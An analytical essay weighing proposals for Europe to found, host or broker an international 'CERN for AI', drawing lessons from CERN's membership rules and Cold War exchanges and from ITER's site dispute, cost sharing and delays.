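# Europe as host or neutral broker for an international AI project

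## The proposal: Europe as founder, host or broker

Since about 2017, scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed that European governments build a shared public laboratory for artificial intelligence (AI). Some hope that countries outside Europe would later join, making it an international project. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 and other countries later joined. A related idea is for Europe to act as a broker between the United States and China, which lead in AI and distrust each other. Europe could offer them a meeting place, or the technical means to check that each keeps its promises.

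### Why states would share a laboratory

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best in existence at the time. That level keeps rising, so a laboratory that reaches it has to keep spending to stay there. Much of the money goes on compute, the computing power developers use to train, test and run models, measured in chips, chip-hours or total operations. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Brussels think tank CFG (Centre for Future Generations), estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used roughly 10 billion times as many operations as the largest in 2010.

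During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers are good. This is a fixed cost, paid before anyone uses the model and the same for one user as for a hundred million. If one training run costs €1 billion, ten states that each train their own model spend €10 billion in total and end up with ten similar models. If they train one together, they pay €100 million each and every state gets the whole model, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Each state would still have to pay for running the model, which costs more as use grows because every answer requires computation on chips.

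A billion dollars is about the right scale for a frontier training run. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from 2026, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. A laboratory costs far more than one run, since it needs its own chips and has to run many experiments. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €30–35 billion over three years for computing infrastructure, and judged the investment too large for any single European government or company. Germany and France could probably afford it, since their yearly budgets run to hundreds of billions, but it is easy to believe that no single government would put that much into one laboratory.

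### Founder, host and neutral broker

People who want Europe to lead an international AI project may want it to be a founder, a host or a neutral broker. A founder is a state or group that starts a project and has the advantage of writing its first rules before others join. A host is the state or union where the project is located and whose law applies to it. The host issues the visas, and its courts hear disputes unless a treaty gives the project immunity. A neutral broker is a party that rivals trust to convene them, hold shared assets or check compliance because it favours neither, and it has little to rely on besides that reputation.

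France helped found CERN and hosts part of its site, but it would fail as a neutral broker between Russia and Ukraine. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council of member states that runs CERN suspended Russia's observer status. The London policy institute Chatham House counts this as a protection built into CERN's design, and perhaps it is, but no Russian government would accept France or the council as an impartial judge of the dispute. A country can also provide neutral ground without being a founder. Vienna served as neutral ground for Cold War negotiations, and Austria had founded neither of the alliances that met there.

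### Which Europe

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, with common laws, a common budget and an executive, the European Commission. The member states keep their own treasuries and foreign policies, and a few of them can go ahead without the rest. Seven of them and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026 because, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), no European country or company could assemble the resources alone.

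Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU, so they have no vote on its laws and take part in its research programmes only by agreement. Yet some of the strengths that advocates attribute to Europe are in these two countries. CERN is headquartered in Switzerland, and CFG says the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has expertise in areas where the continent lags.

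CERN rests on a treaty between states that predates the EU, and it is not an EU body. A European AI laboratory could therefore be either an EU institution in, say, Germany, with the Commission taking part in decisions and EU law in force, or a treaty organisation in Geneva that Britain or Japan could join on the same terms as France. The two would differ considerably in who could join and who could expel members.

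### The argument in five premises

The case for Europe as the starting point of an international project has five premises:

1. Europe can start a project worth joining.
2. The project's rules would let outsiders in.
3. Outsiders would want to join.
4. Other countries trust Europe where they do not trust the United States or China.
5. Washington could not, or would not, stop it.

Europe could set up a laboratory for itself and friendly countries without Beijing's trust. To act as a broker, Europe would not need a laboratory worth joining, but it would need both Beijing and Washington to trust it, and Washington to tolerate its role.

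CFG, the think tank that has argued longest for Europe to found an international AI project, has lowered its expectations of what such a project could achieve. Its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposed an institution that could one day advance the most capable AI systems in the world, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with comparatively few resources, as a reason for optimism. A year later, CFG wrote that Europe was unlikely to match the best American and Chinese laboratories, because the money, compute and talent required had outgrown what European institutions could raise in time. Figures in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) support the later view. The paper, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most useful cognitive work), put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier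 and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent.

A European model six months behind the leading ones would be worse than what a Canadian ministry can already rent from an American company. The project would therefore have to offer something a subscription does not, perhaps a say in how the model behaves or access that no foreign company can withdraw. CFG's case now relies on research that companies neglect, since the leading ones tend to pursue similar strategies. Judging what Europe can afford requires looking at the budget of the December 2026 laboratory and the cost estimates for rival plans.

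Open membership is awkward for a project that governments present to voters as a way to depend less on foreigners. CFG's 2025 blueprint keeps control with the member countries, which at first would be the EU states, their partners in the European Economic Area such as Norway, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later through tiered membership, in which full members, associates and observers have different votes, costs and access. CFG wants the tiers partly to protect sensitive technology, so the outermost members might be able to attend meetings but do little else. By 2026 CFG wanted the project open from the start to Japan and South Korea as well. CERN is the precedent for rules that let a European laboratory admit more countries. The CFG blueprint, the December 2026 laboratory and Switzerland's exclusion from EU programmes all bear on whether the EU would write such rules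 today.

The proposal assumes that countries outside Europe would join. The most likely to do so are middle powers, states with significant AI talent, money or infrastructure but too little to stay at the frontier alone. CFG calls them bridge powers and points out that several have what Europe lacks, such as advanced memory chips from South Korea and chipmaking materials and equipment from Japan. But they have alternatives. The United Arab Emirates went directly to frontier companies for its national AI infrastructure, and every candidate has its own ties to Washington and Beijing to maintain. Plans for a coalition of middle powers are relevant to whether outsiders would join, as is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, which brought together the United States, China and Russia.

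The 2026 policy options give the fullest version of the claim about trust. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit some kind of training, each would want to know that the other was complying, but neither would believe the other's inspectors. CFG argues that Europe could supply the checks: hardware that reports where chips are and what sort of task they are running, cryptographic methods that let an inspector assess a model without seeing how it works inside, and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. CFG compares this role to Vienna's in the Cold War.

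The comparison makes Europe look more neutral than it is. Austria belonged to neither alliance, while most EU states are American allies, and Negele and colleagues describe a continent that depends on the United States for security guarantees, energy supplies and digital infrastructure. CFG acknowledges that both powers would have to agree to the scheme and that Europe could end up looking partisan. Founding a laboratory also makes brokering harder, because the closer a European laboratory gets to the frontier, the more Europe looks like a third competitor. CFG replies that a mediator needs a deep understanding of frontier systems even if it builds none, which is reasonable but leaves open how an outsider would acquire that understanding. The relevant evidence on Europe as a broker is its part in the Iran nuclear deal and its place in the US–China talks on AI.

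The claim that the United States could not stop the project is separate from the claim that it would not. The United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to goods or technology, on chips and AI models, and Europe cannot fill a large data centre with only its own parts. Europe does have strong leverage through ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the makers of advanced chips need, but Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. The project therefore depends on the United States choosing to tolerate it, because an ally runs it, because the results are useful, or because it is too small to bother with. The last reason is hard to reconcile with a project worth joining. The model cut-off of June 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of how far Europe depends on American goodwill.

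### Training frontier models or studying safety

How demanding the premises are depends on what the laboratory does. A project that trains frontier models has to match the spending of the world's richest companies every year. A project limited to safety research would cost less and threaten fewer people, because it would study how AI systems fail and how to make them reliable, and leave the largest models to others.

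A safety project would also depend on others. Chatham House says such a body would need its own data centres, staff to manage relations with companies and governments, and privileged access to the newest commercial models and the data behind them. Just as a frontier project would stop if it could not get chips, a safety project would stop if the companies, most of them American or Chinese, withheld their models. Leading companies had promised to give selected researchers access, but Chatham House was unsure how much those promises would mean without legal requirements. The companies would also have a legitimate reason to refuse, since proper testing can require a copy of the model, which could leak.

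Some plans fall between a safety project and a frontier project. The laboratory that CFG proposed in 2026 would mainly work on the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, and would test other people's models as a sideline. It would not try to beat the leading companies, but it would have frontier-scale compute, so its costs would be closer to those of a frontier project.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

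The label "CERN for AI" covers all of these and more. The psychologist Gary Marcus held up CERN as a model at a summit in Geneva in June 2017, and TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) shows that he meant a global collaboration with no special place for Europe. According to Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, the founders of Cairne, a European network of AI laboratories that began as CLAIRE, started campaigning the same year for a more European version, with a publicly funded central hub and a network of research clusters around it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, adopted the comparison in July 2024. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records the label's use for a decentralised network that pools computing power, while the policy researcher Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, used it for nearly the opposite, a merger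 of frontier AI efforts into one highly secure project. Hoos and Irgens of Cairne object angrily, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, that the Commission has attached the name to schemes that fall far short of CERN, namely the AI gigafactories, a series of large computing centres across Europe, and AI for Science, which they describe as largely a bundle of calls for research funding. The real CERN, they write, has a treaty, independence from industry and the Commission, a scientist as well as a politician from each member on its governing body, funding that lasts for decades, a single site, and visiting researchers who take what they learned home. They are plainly right that the gigafactories lack a treaty and a single site. But they are also campaigning for a rival scheme, and Rüland reports that other AI researchers reject the single site as a requirement, because AI computing,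 unlike a particle collider, does not have to be in one place.

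## CERN: how a European laboratory took in outside states

CERN studies the smallest parts of matter by accelerating particles to nearly the speed of light and making them collide. By the late 1940s, particle accelerators cost more than most European countries could pay, and European physicists were leaving for the United States. CERN describes its founders' aims as rebuilding European science, stopping that loss of talent, and giving countries that had just fought a war a peaceful project to work on together.

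Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949 and a resolution that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in Florence in 1950. The American physicist Isidor Rabi gave the idea of a European laboratory momentum at UNESCO that year, according to Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. UNESCO's consultants turned Rabi's proposal into a plan for an accelerator laboratory in 1951, and European governments set up a provisional council in February 1952.

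The founding convention opened for signature in Paris in July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the twelve founders as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia was communist but outside the Soviet bloc.

Rabi had also endorsed a report on how science could serve American foreign policy, including the containment of communism in Europe. In 1953, French communist newspapers attacked CERN as a scheme to make European talent serve the United States, and a left-wing party in Geneva tried to stop construction with a referendum, which failed. The newspapers exaggerated, since the United States never joined and Europeans paid for the laboratory, but the American government had its own reasons to welcome CERN. A European AI laboratory meant to reduce dependence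 on American companies could not count on the same encouragement.

### The rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) restricts the organisation to pure science. Article II bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A country that never joins can therefore read all of CERN's results. In return for their contributions, members get a say in running the laboratory, staff jobs and training for their citizens, and contracts for their companies.

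Each member pays a share of the budget roughly equal to its share of the members' combined national income. The Council of member states sets these shares every three years, using average net national income over the latest three years for which figures are available. The Council can also cap the largest shares and reduce what poorer members pay.

Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, however much it contributes, so Germany and Estonia each have 4 per cent of the votes among today's 25 members. Most decisions need a simple majority. Adopting the budget takes two-thirds of the states voting, while approving a new programme or appointing the director-general takes two-thirds of all members, which is now 17. No large contributor can veto any of these decisions, though according to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council in practice looks for something close to unanimity. Each state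 sends one delegate from its government and one to represent its scientists, and CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

Admitting a state is much harder than approving ordinary business. The applicant notifies the Council's president, who must tell the members at least three months before they discuss the request. Every member must then agree, so any of the 25 current members can block an application, as can any state that joins later.

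New members also make a special contribution towards what the others have already spent on facilities, and the Council uses it to reduce what those members owe. This rule is sensible when the facilities last, as with the tunnel that CERN dug in the 1980s for one collider and now uses for its successor. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a country joining an AI laboratory in its sixth year might reasonably refuse to pay for chips bought in the first.

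### Sixty years to the first non-European member

CERN grew slowly even within Europe. Austria joined in 1959 and Spain in 1961, but Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both for financial reasons, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. Spain rejoined in 1983 and Portugal joined in 1985, bringing CERN to fourteen members, two more than at its founding in 1954.

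The end of the Cold War expanded CERN's membership more than anything CERN itself had done. Finland and Poland joined in 1991, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in 1992, and Bulgaria in 1999. The Czech Republic and Slovakia each rejoined after Czechoslovakia split.

For more than half a century, it was unclear whether a country outside Europe could join CERN. The convention describes CERN's purpose as collaboration "among European States", but its article on membership refers only to "other States". According to CERN Courier (2014), the laboratory's magazine, the founders argued about whether to admit members from outside Europe, failed to agree, and deliberately left the wording open. The Council returned to the question several times and each time kept membership European. When it eventually changed its mind, the open wording meant it could extend membership beyond Europe by resolution, without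 asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

In June 2010, the CERN Council opened full membership to states anywhere in the world and created associate membership, which also became a required step towards full membership (CERN, 2010). Cyprus, Israel, Serbia, Slovenia and Turkey had already applied. Israel became an associate in October 2011 and then won a unanimous vote for full membership (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel voted full member of CERN, first non-European country to be admitted*). It joined in 2014, sixty years after CERN's convention took effect, and is still the only full member outside Europe.

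Romania joined CERN in 2016, Serbia in 2019, Estonia in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025. Slovenia joined at least fifteen years after applying. Estonia's application took six years, according to Research Professional News' *Estonia becomes Cern's 24th member state* (2024), although the country had cooperated with CERN for three decades. Cyprus and Turkey are still associate members.

The present tiers work as follows:

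| Status | What the state pays | Place in the Council | Who has it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | A share of the budget based on national income | One vote | 25 states, all European except Israel |
| Associate member | A reduced contribution | A seat except at closed sessions, no vote | 11 states: Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine |
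| Observer | No regular share, but usually a large past contribution to the machines | Open sessions only, no vote | The United States and Japan, for the main collider; also the EU and UNESCO |
| Cooperation agreement | Whatever the partners agree for each project | None | More than 40 states, including China, Iran and South Korea |

In 2010 the Council also resolved to phase out observer status for states, yet the United States and Japan still have it. Enlargement has achieved less than the Council hoped. CERN Courier reported in 2014 that CERN needed more contributors because the next big collider would be too expensive for the existing members. Some of the obvious candidates were already holding back for political or financial reasons. Twelve years later the United States, Japan and China, the states that could contribute most, are neither members nor associate members and have been content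 with the lower tiers.

### Using the machines without joining

Scientists can work at CERN even if their country is not a member. CERN spends much of its budget on accelerators, while separate collaborations of universities and institutes build and run most of the experiments, the huge detectors that record the collisions. Each institute and its funding agency sign a memorandum that specifies the money, equipment and staff they will provide. CERN calls this non-institutional participation because it comes with no place in the governing bodies.

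More than 600 institutes around the world use CERN's facilities. The number of users grew from just over 6,000 in 2004 to almost 11,000 in 2014, and non-member states accounted for more of the growth than members did. People who call CERN a global laboratory are mostly describing its users. Its governance has remained European, with one exception.

This means a European AI laboratory could become useful to the world long before its members agreed on whom to admit. But outside users have little control over such a laboratory, and a government in Seoul or Brasília that worries about depending on foreign AI may want more than access that others can revoke. CFG's proposed tiers for an AI laboratory have the same problem.

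### What brought the Americans

The United States was building its own collider in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider, which it planned to make the world's most powerful. Congress cancelled the project in 1993. The House of Representatives voted almost two to one against a spending bill that contained $640 million for it, according to the American Institute of Physics. In December 1994 CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. American physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies would have to go to Geneva.

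On 8 December 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million in kind, meaning in equipment and services. It was the country's first significant contribution to building an accelerator abroad and, CERN (1997) noted, the first agreement between CERN and the US government. The contribution covered $200 million in parts for the accelerator and $331 million in parts for its two largest detectors. Three American national laboratories would spend $110 million of the accelerator's share, and American companies would receive the other $90 million in orders.

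The United States capped its contribution, which AIP's *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997) put at about a tenth of the cost of the collider and detectors. In the same month, the CERN Council made the United States an observer. Japan, India, Russia and Canada had already made their own agreements. Japan's was the first and provided 8.85 billion yen.

Some members of Congress nearly blocked the deal because they resented Europe's lack of support for the Texas collider, according to *Revised LHC deal quiets congress* (1997) in the journal *Science*. Representative James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House science committee, led a successful effort to have the draft agreement rewritten. They still accepted the deal in the end. The physicist Homer Neal summed up the reasons in The University Record's *U-M scientists to help build world’s largest particle accelerator*, where he predicted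 that from 2005 the frontier of the field would probably be in Geneva. CERN expected about a quarter of America's experimental particle physicists to do research there.

The order of events matters for the AI proposal. Europeans had founded the laboratory, run it for forty years and voted to build the machine before the Americans signed anything. Even then, countries outside Europe together supplied only about 10 per cent of the accelerator, by CERN Courier's estimate. They took part because they could not get such a machine at home, and CERN's would be the only one after a rival government dropped out.

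It is hard to see an equivalent in AI. American AI companies do not need a vote in Congress to build their next data centre, and anyone can already rent a frontier model from them. A European laboratory could offer outsiders something else, such as large amounts of compute for academic research, but it would have to be really scarce. The international fusion reactor ITER took the opposite route and brought the great powers in as partners before anyone built the machine.

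### Physicists across the Iron Curtain

CERN's reputation for neutrality comes largely from its dealings with the Soviet Union. These began in 1955, when the Soviet delegation at a conference in Geneva informally proposed taking part. CERN had suspended admissions for at least two years, and it refused. Hof and colleagues found that Soviet officials were suspicious too. Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister responsible for nuclear weapons and energy, argued that the United States had orchestrated CERN's creation and that contributing money would not guarantee the communist countries access in a crisis.

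The Soviet ministry advised its leaders to found a laboratory of their own. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries, including China, set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. CERN's founding thus first led the socialist bloc to build its own equivalent. China or the United States might well respond to a successful European AI project by doing the same.

The two laboratories began cooperating later. Scientists suggested exchange visits in 1957. According to CERN, the Council approved them in December 1959, after every delegation had agreed, on condition that they were reciprocal. Three physicists from Dubna arrived in July 1960 for six months.

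The exchange became much more ambitious in 1967, when a Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, reached 76 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of particle energy), compared with 28 for CERN's. That July CERN signed an agreement to work there, offering equipment and expertise in return for access. The collaboration continued despite the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the first results came out in 1969. According to Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969), this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had both supplied apparatus for work on the same instrument.

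Western export controls complicated CERN's shipments to the Soviet bloc. Switzerland interpreted the rules generously and let CERN declare its own shipments, but CERN needed permission from other governments to ship components that came from their countries. The European governments agreed. The United States blocked a laser and similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement. An AI laboratory in Geneva that relied on American chips would need many more such permissions.

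CERN's exchanges with the Soviet Union show that a Western European laboratory on neutral soil could work with a hostile power for years. They are weaker evidence that Europe can act as a broker. Both sides intended to publish the physics, so neither had to trust CERN with a secret. Soviet exchanges with American laboratories went ahead without CERN as an intermediary, on stricter terms. CERN's member governments also wanted the contact, above all France, where Charles de Gaulle was seeking closer relations with Moscow as relations with Washington worsened.

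### The break with Russia, and the Dubna exception

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023, it decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023). Russian citizens could stay if they worked for an institution outside Russia.

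About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war, several hundred of them from Dubna, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that allowed them to stay, and roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN and its partners took over Russian commitments of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. CERN can manage these sums, but it would cost an AI laboratory more to replace a country it relied on for chips or electricity.

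The Russian foreign ministry called the decision politically motivated, as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* reported. The decision was political, even if one thinks it was right, because the governments behind CERN sided with Ukraine, an associate member, against Russia, an observer. Any state considering whether to put people or money into a European AI laboratory would have to expect the same if it fell out with the members.

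In June 2024, however, the Council chose to keep its separate agreement with JINR in Dubna, although Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, wrote that restrictions from March 2022 would stay in place. Existing work can continue, but CERN and JINR may not start new joint projects, and only scientists already involved can take part. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, JINR's participation continues.

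CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, told Swissinfo that the exception was justified because JINR is an international organisation much like CERN. Ukraine's representative on the Council, Borys Grynyov, objected that Russia dominates it. Nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia, which supports Grynyov's objection. Still, JINR's legal form as a body of many states gave the Council a reason to keep this one link after cutting the others. This is a modest argument for setting up an AI project as a treaty organisation, at least if its members want it to survive disputes between them.

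### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments could share particle physics because little else depended on it. No company was building a rival to the LHC, and the results had no obvious use in a weapon. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes frontier AI as nearly the opposite. Governments fear it could help people make cyberweapons or even biological weapons. A handful of very large companies develop it, and Belfield expected training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later.

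Belfield's models come mostly from nuclear energy, which is subject to inspections and limits on who may obtain materials. For joint development, Belfield proposes a heavily secured partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States. This differs considerably from CERN, whose treaty requires it to publish its results.

The duty to publish would be the hardest of CERN's rules to apply to an AI laboratory. If the laboratory released its best model in full, any government or criminal group could copy it, and countries would have one less reason to join. If it kept the model secret, members would have to decide whether to trust each applicant with it, and one nervous member could block its admission. CERN's convention also lets a state withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security interests. That exception is tolerable in particle physics,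 but in AI a government could use it to withhold almost anything of value.

CERN's slow pace is another problem. In 1977 its planners were already thinking about reusing a future tunnel for a later machine, which became the LHC. In December 1997 they expected to finish it in 2005, but it began physics research in March 2010, 33 years after those first discussions. CERN could tolerate delays because it no longer faced a bigger rival machine after Congress cancelled the Texas collider in 1993. In AI, CFG puts the growth in the cost of a frontier training run at a factor of 2.4 a year. If that continued, the cost would rise about 190-fold in the six years that Estonia's application took. Growth may well slow, but a project that admitted members at CERN's speed would still be negotiating with the first outsiders when its original computers were obsolete.

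Defenders of the comparison can point out that other fields have used it successfully. Biology, like AI, does not need a giant collider, yet the European Molecular Biology Laboratory exists, and Rüland notes that its promoters presented it as a CERN for their subject. CERN Courier also counts CERN as the model for SESAME, a shared research facility in the Middle East. But neither had to compete with the richest companies in the world.

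CERN's founders were in much the same position as Europe's AI researchers today. They were losing talent to the United States, and few sciences were more sensitive in 1950 than nuclear physics. The United States and Britain had obtained the uranium of the Belgian Congo through secret wartime contracts, and in 1947 Washington treated the exchange of nuclear research as conditional on how Belgium dealt with its communists. The founders nevertheless found a part of the field that governments were willing to share, ruled out military work in the treaty, and by 1960 had an accelerator more powerful than Dubna's.

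I find this reply persuasive about the founding of a laboratory, but it supports a narrower one than many advocates have in mind.

CERN's founders left bombs and reactors to national governments and shared only research that none of them needed to keep secret. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that leaves the most capable models to others and works on problems whose solutions its members would be glad for others to copy.

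## ITER: Europe as host to the United States, China and Russia

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, next to the Cadarache nuclear research centre. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine plasma, a gas hot enough to fuse. It is meant to show that fusion can work as a source of power, and a later prototype would have to generate the electricity. Its members are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India, which makes it the nearest precedent for Europe hosting rival powers that develop a strategic technology together.

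Europe hosts ITER, but the superpowers started it. GPS Daily's *Fusion project with Russia faces rough sea* traces the project to a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States then designed the reactor under the auspices of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency in Vienna. The great powers helped write the rules, unlike at CERN, and the partners finished the design before they agreed where to build the reactor.

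### The contest over the site

Europe offered a site at Cadarache, in France, and Japan offered one at Rokkasho, in the north of the country. The six partners at the time split evenly. China and Russia backed the French site, while the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese one, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). The deadlock lasted 18 months.

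Europe threatened to build ITER without some of its partners, but also offered to pay more. After talks at the IAEA broke down in November 2004, EU governments authorised the Commission to go ahead at Cadarache with as many partners as would join. Space War reported that France was willing to double its contribution and that Tokyo denounced Europe's methods. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* describes moments when Europe looked ready to build without the countries that favoured Japan.

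The Broader Approach, a package of research facilities, was offered as compensation to whichever side did not get the reactor, according to ITER's *28 June 2005*. In May 2005, Europe and Japan also agreed how the host and the other partners would divide the investment costs, which the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) put at €4.6 billion. At least officially, neither side yet knew whether it would be the host, so both had a reason to keep the terms fair.

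Japan withdrew its bid in Moscow on 28 June 2005. Under the deal, the EU would pay half the cost and the five other partners the rest, as IndustryWeek's *France Edges Out Japan To Win Futuristic Nuclear Project* reported. Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize* lists what Japan received:

- a tenth of Europe's procurement for the reactor
- more staff posts than its 10 per cent share of the cost would justify
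- European support for a Japanese director-general
- €339 million from the EU towards research projects in Japan
- European support for Japan as the site of a later demonstration reactor, if the partners ever build one together

Nuclear Engineering International put Japan's share of the 200 research posts at about 20 per cent, twice its share of the cost. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, told Physics Today that Japan gave way because it wanted the reactor built and feared that more delay would harm fusion research. The United States welcomed the decision, according to CORDIS's *US government welcomes ITER decision*, although it had backed Rokkasho. Its willingness to stay in a strategic project after losing the argument over the site is encouraging for people who want Europe to host an AI laboratory, though the choice was only between two allies.

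### What the host pays and what it controls

According to ITER, Europe pays 45.6 per cent of construction costs and each other member pays 9.1 per cent. Europe's share probably fell from 50 per cent because India joined six months after the site decision. With six other members each paying a fifth as much as Europe, Europe's share is five elevenths, or about 45 per cent. It falls to 34 per cent once the reactor is running.

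The members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it took effect on 24 October 2007. The full text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The agreement puts a council of all the members in charge. The Council must be unanimous to choose the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, failing that, holds a vote weighted to reflect members' contributions. Europe, the largest contributor, therefore has the most votes on routine business, but Russia or India can block the appointment of a director-general, whereas at CERN two-thirds of the members can appoint one over the objections of the rest.

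The agreement also gives extra duties to the host, which is formally Euratom, the EU's sister organisation for nuclear energy. Euratom must provide free land, roads fit for very large components, and enough grid capacity to supply 120 megawatts continuously and up to 500 in pulses. In return it has a veto over the Council's decisions on safety and licensing, and ITER has to obey French law in those areas. A European host of an AI laboratory would probably want the same veto over decisions involving the EU's AI law. American or Chinese members might find that harder to accept than French rules on radiation.

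### Paying in parts

Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member's domestic agency has its own staff and budget, orders the parts from that member's industry and ships them to France. Russia, for example, is responsible for 25 systems, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies have worked on them, according to the state news outlet Sputnik (2026).

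The ITER organisation gives each package of work a value in its own accounting unit. If a magnet is valued at 100 units, the member that delivers it gets credit for 100, whatever its factories charged. Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency, says the advantage of this system over cash is protection from currency swings. The political advantage is surely larger, because a government can tell its parliament that most of the money stays at home and that its own companies learn to build reactors.

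One drawback is that nobody can say exactly what the reactor costs. ITER once estimated the total at about €13 billion by taking Europe's €6.6 billion estimate for its own part and assuming that every other member built at European prices.

ITER says each member pays part of the cost in exchange for all the results and intellectual property. If a company in one member state invents something during its ITER work, that member must give all the others a free and irrevocable licence to use it for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them a licence on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. These licences remain in force even if a member leaves.

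The automatic licence does not cover trade secrets that a company already had before it started its ITER work. For these, the member has only to make its best efforts to license them or sell the parts. Members may also withhold any technology that their export controls forbid them to transfer.

### Twenty years late

In 2005 the partners expected to finish construction by 2015. "First plasma", the machine's initial test run, was first scheduled for 2018, and in July 2010 the Council moved it to November 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. In 2016 the date moved again, to December 2025, and Energy Bulletin reported that the Council wanted another €4 billion from the members. ITER's 2024 plan schedules fusion experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to start in 2035.

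Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reported that, according to EU auditors, the 2024 plan also moved the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059. The ITER agreement lasts 35 years, until 2042, and the Council can extend it by at most ten years. Extending it to 2059 would require all seven members to ratify an amendment or a new treaty, so Russia, China and the United States could each refuse.

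The cost has grown even faster than the delay. In 2001, construction was estimated at €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion (Research Professional News, *Iter to cost Europe 10bn*, 2017). In October 2025 the auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, and they doubt that the EU can finance it (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, 2026). The two figures for Europe use different years' prices and may not cover exactly the same work, but inflation explains only part of the nearly tenfold rise. Some of the recent increase also came from overdue updates to the estimates. The European Court of Auditors found that in 2023 Fusion for Energy was still basing its estimates on assumptions from 2016.

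ITER attributes the need for a new plan to accumulated delays in assembly, difficulties in demonstrating the reactor's safety, and repairs to critical components. Dividing manufacturing among the members very likely made these problems worse. The director-general is responsible for the quality of the parts but does not employ the people who order them. Replacing a bad supplier is also harder than it would be for an ordinary customer, because moving a component to another country requires the consent of the members concerned, and the member losing the work has a strong reason to refuse.

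CERN built most of the LHC's accelerator with its own members' money and finished about five years late, while ITER is about twenty years behind the 2005 plan. Fusion is a harder problem and nobody had built a reactor of this size, so ITER's structure does not explain all of the delay.

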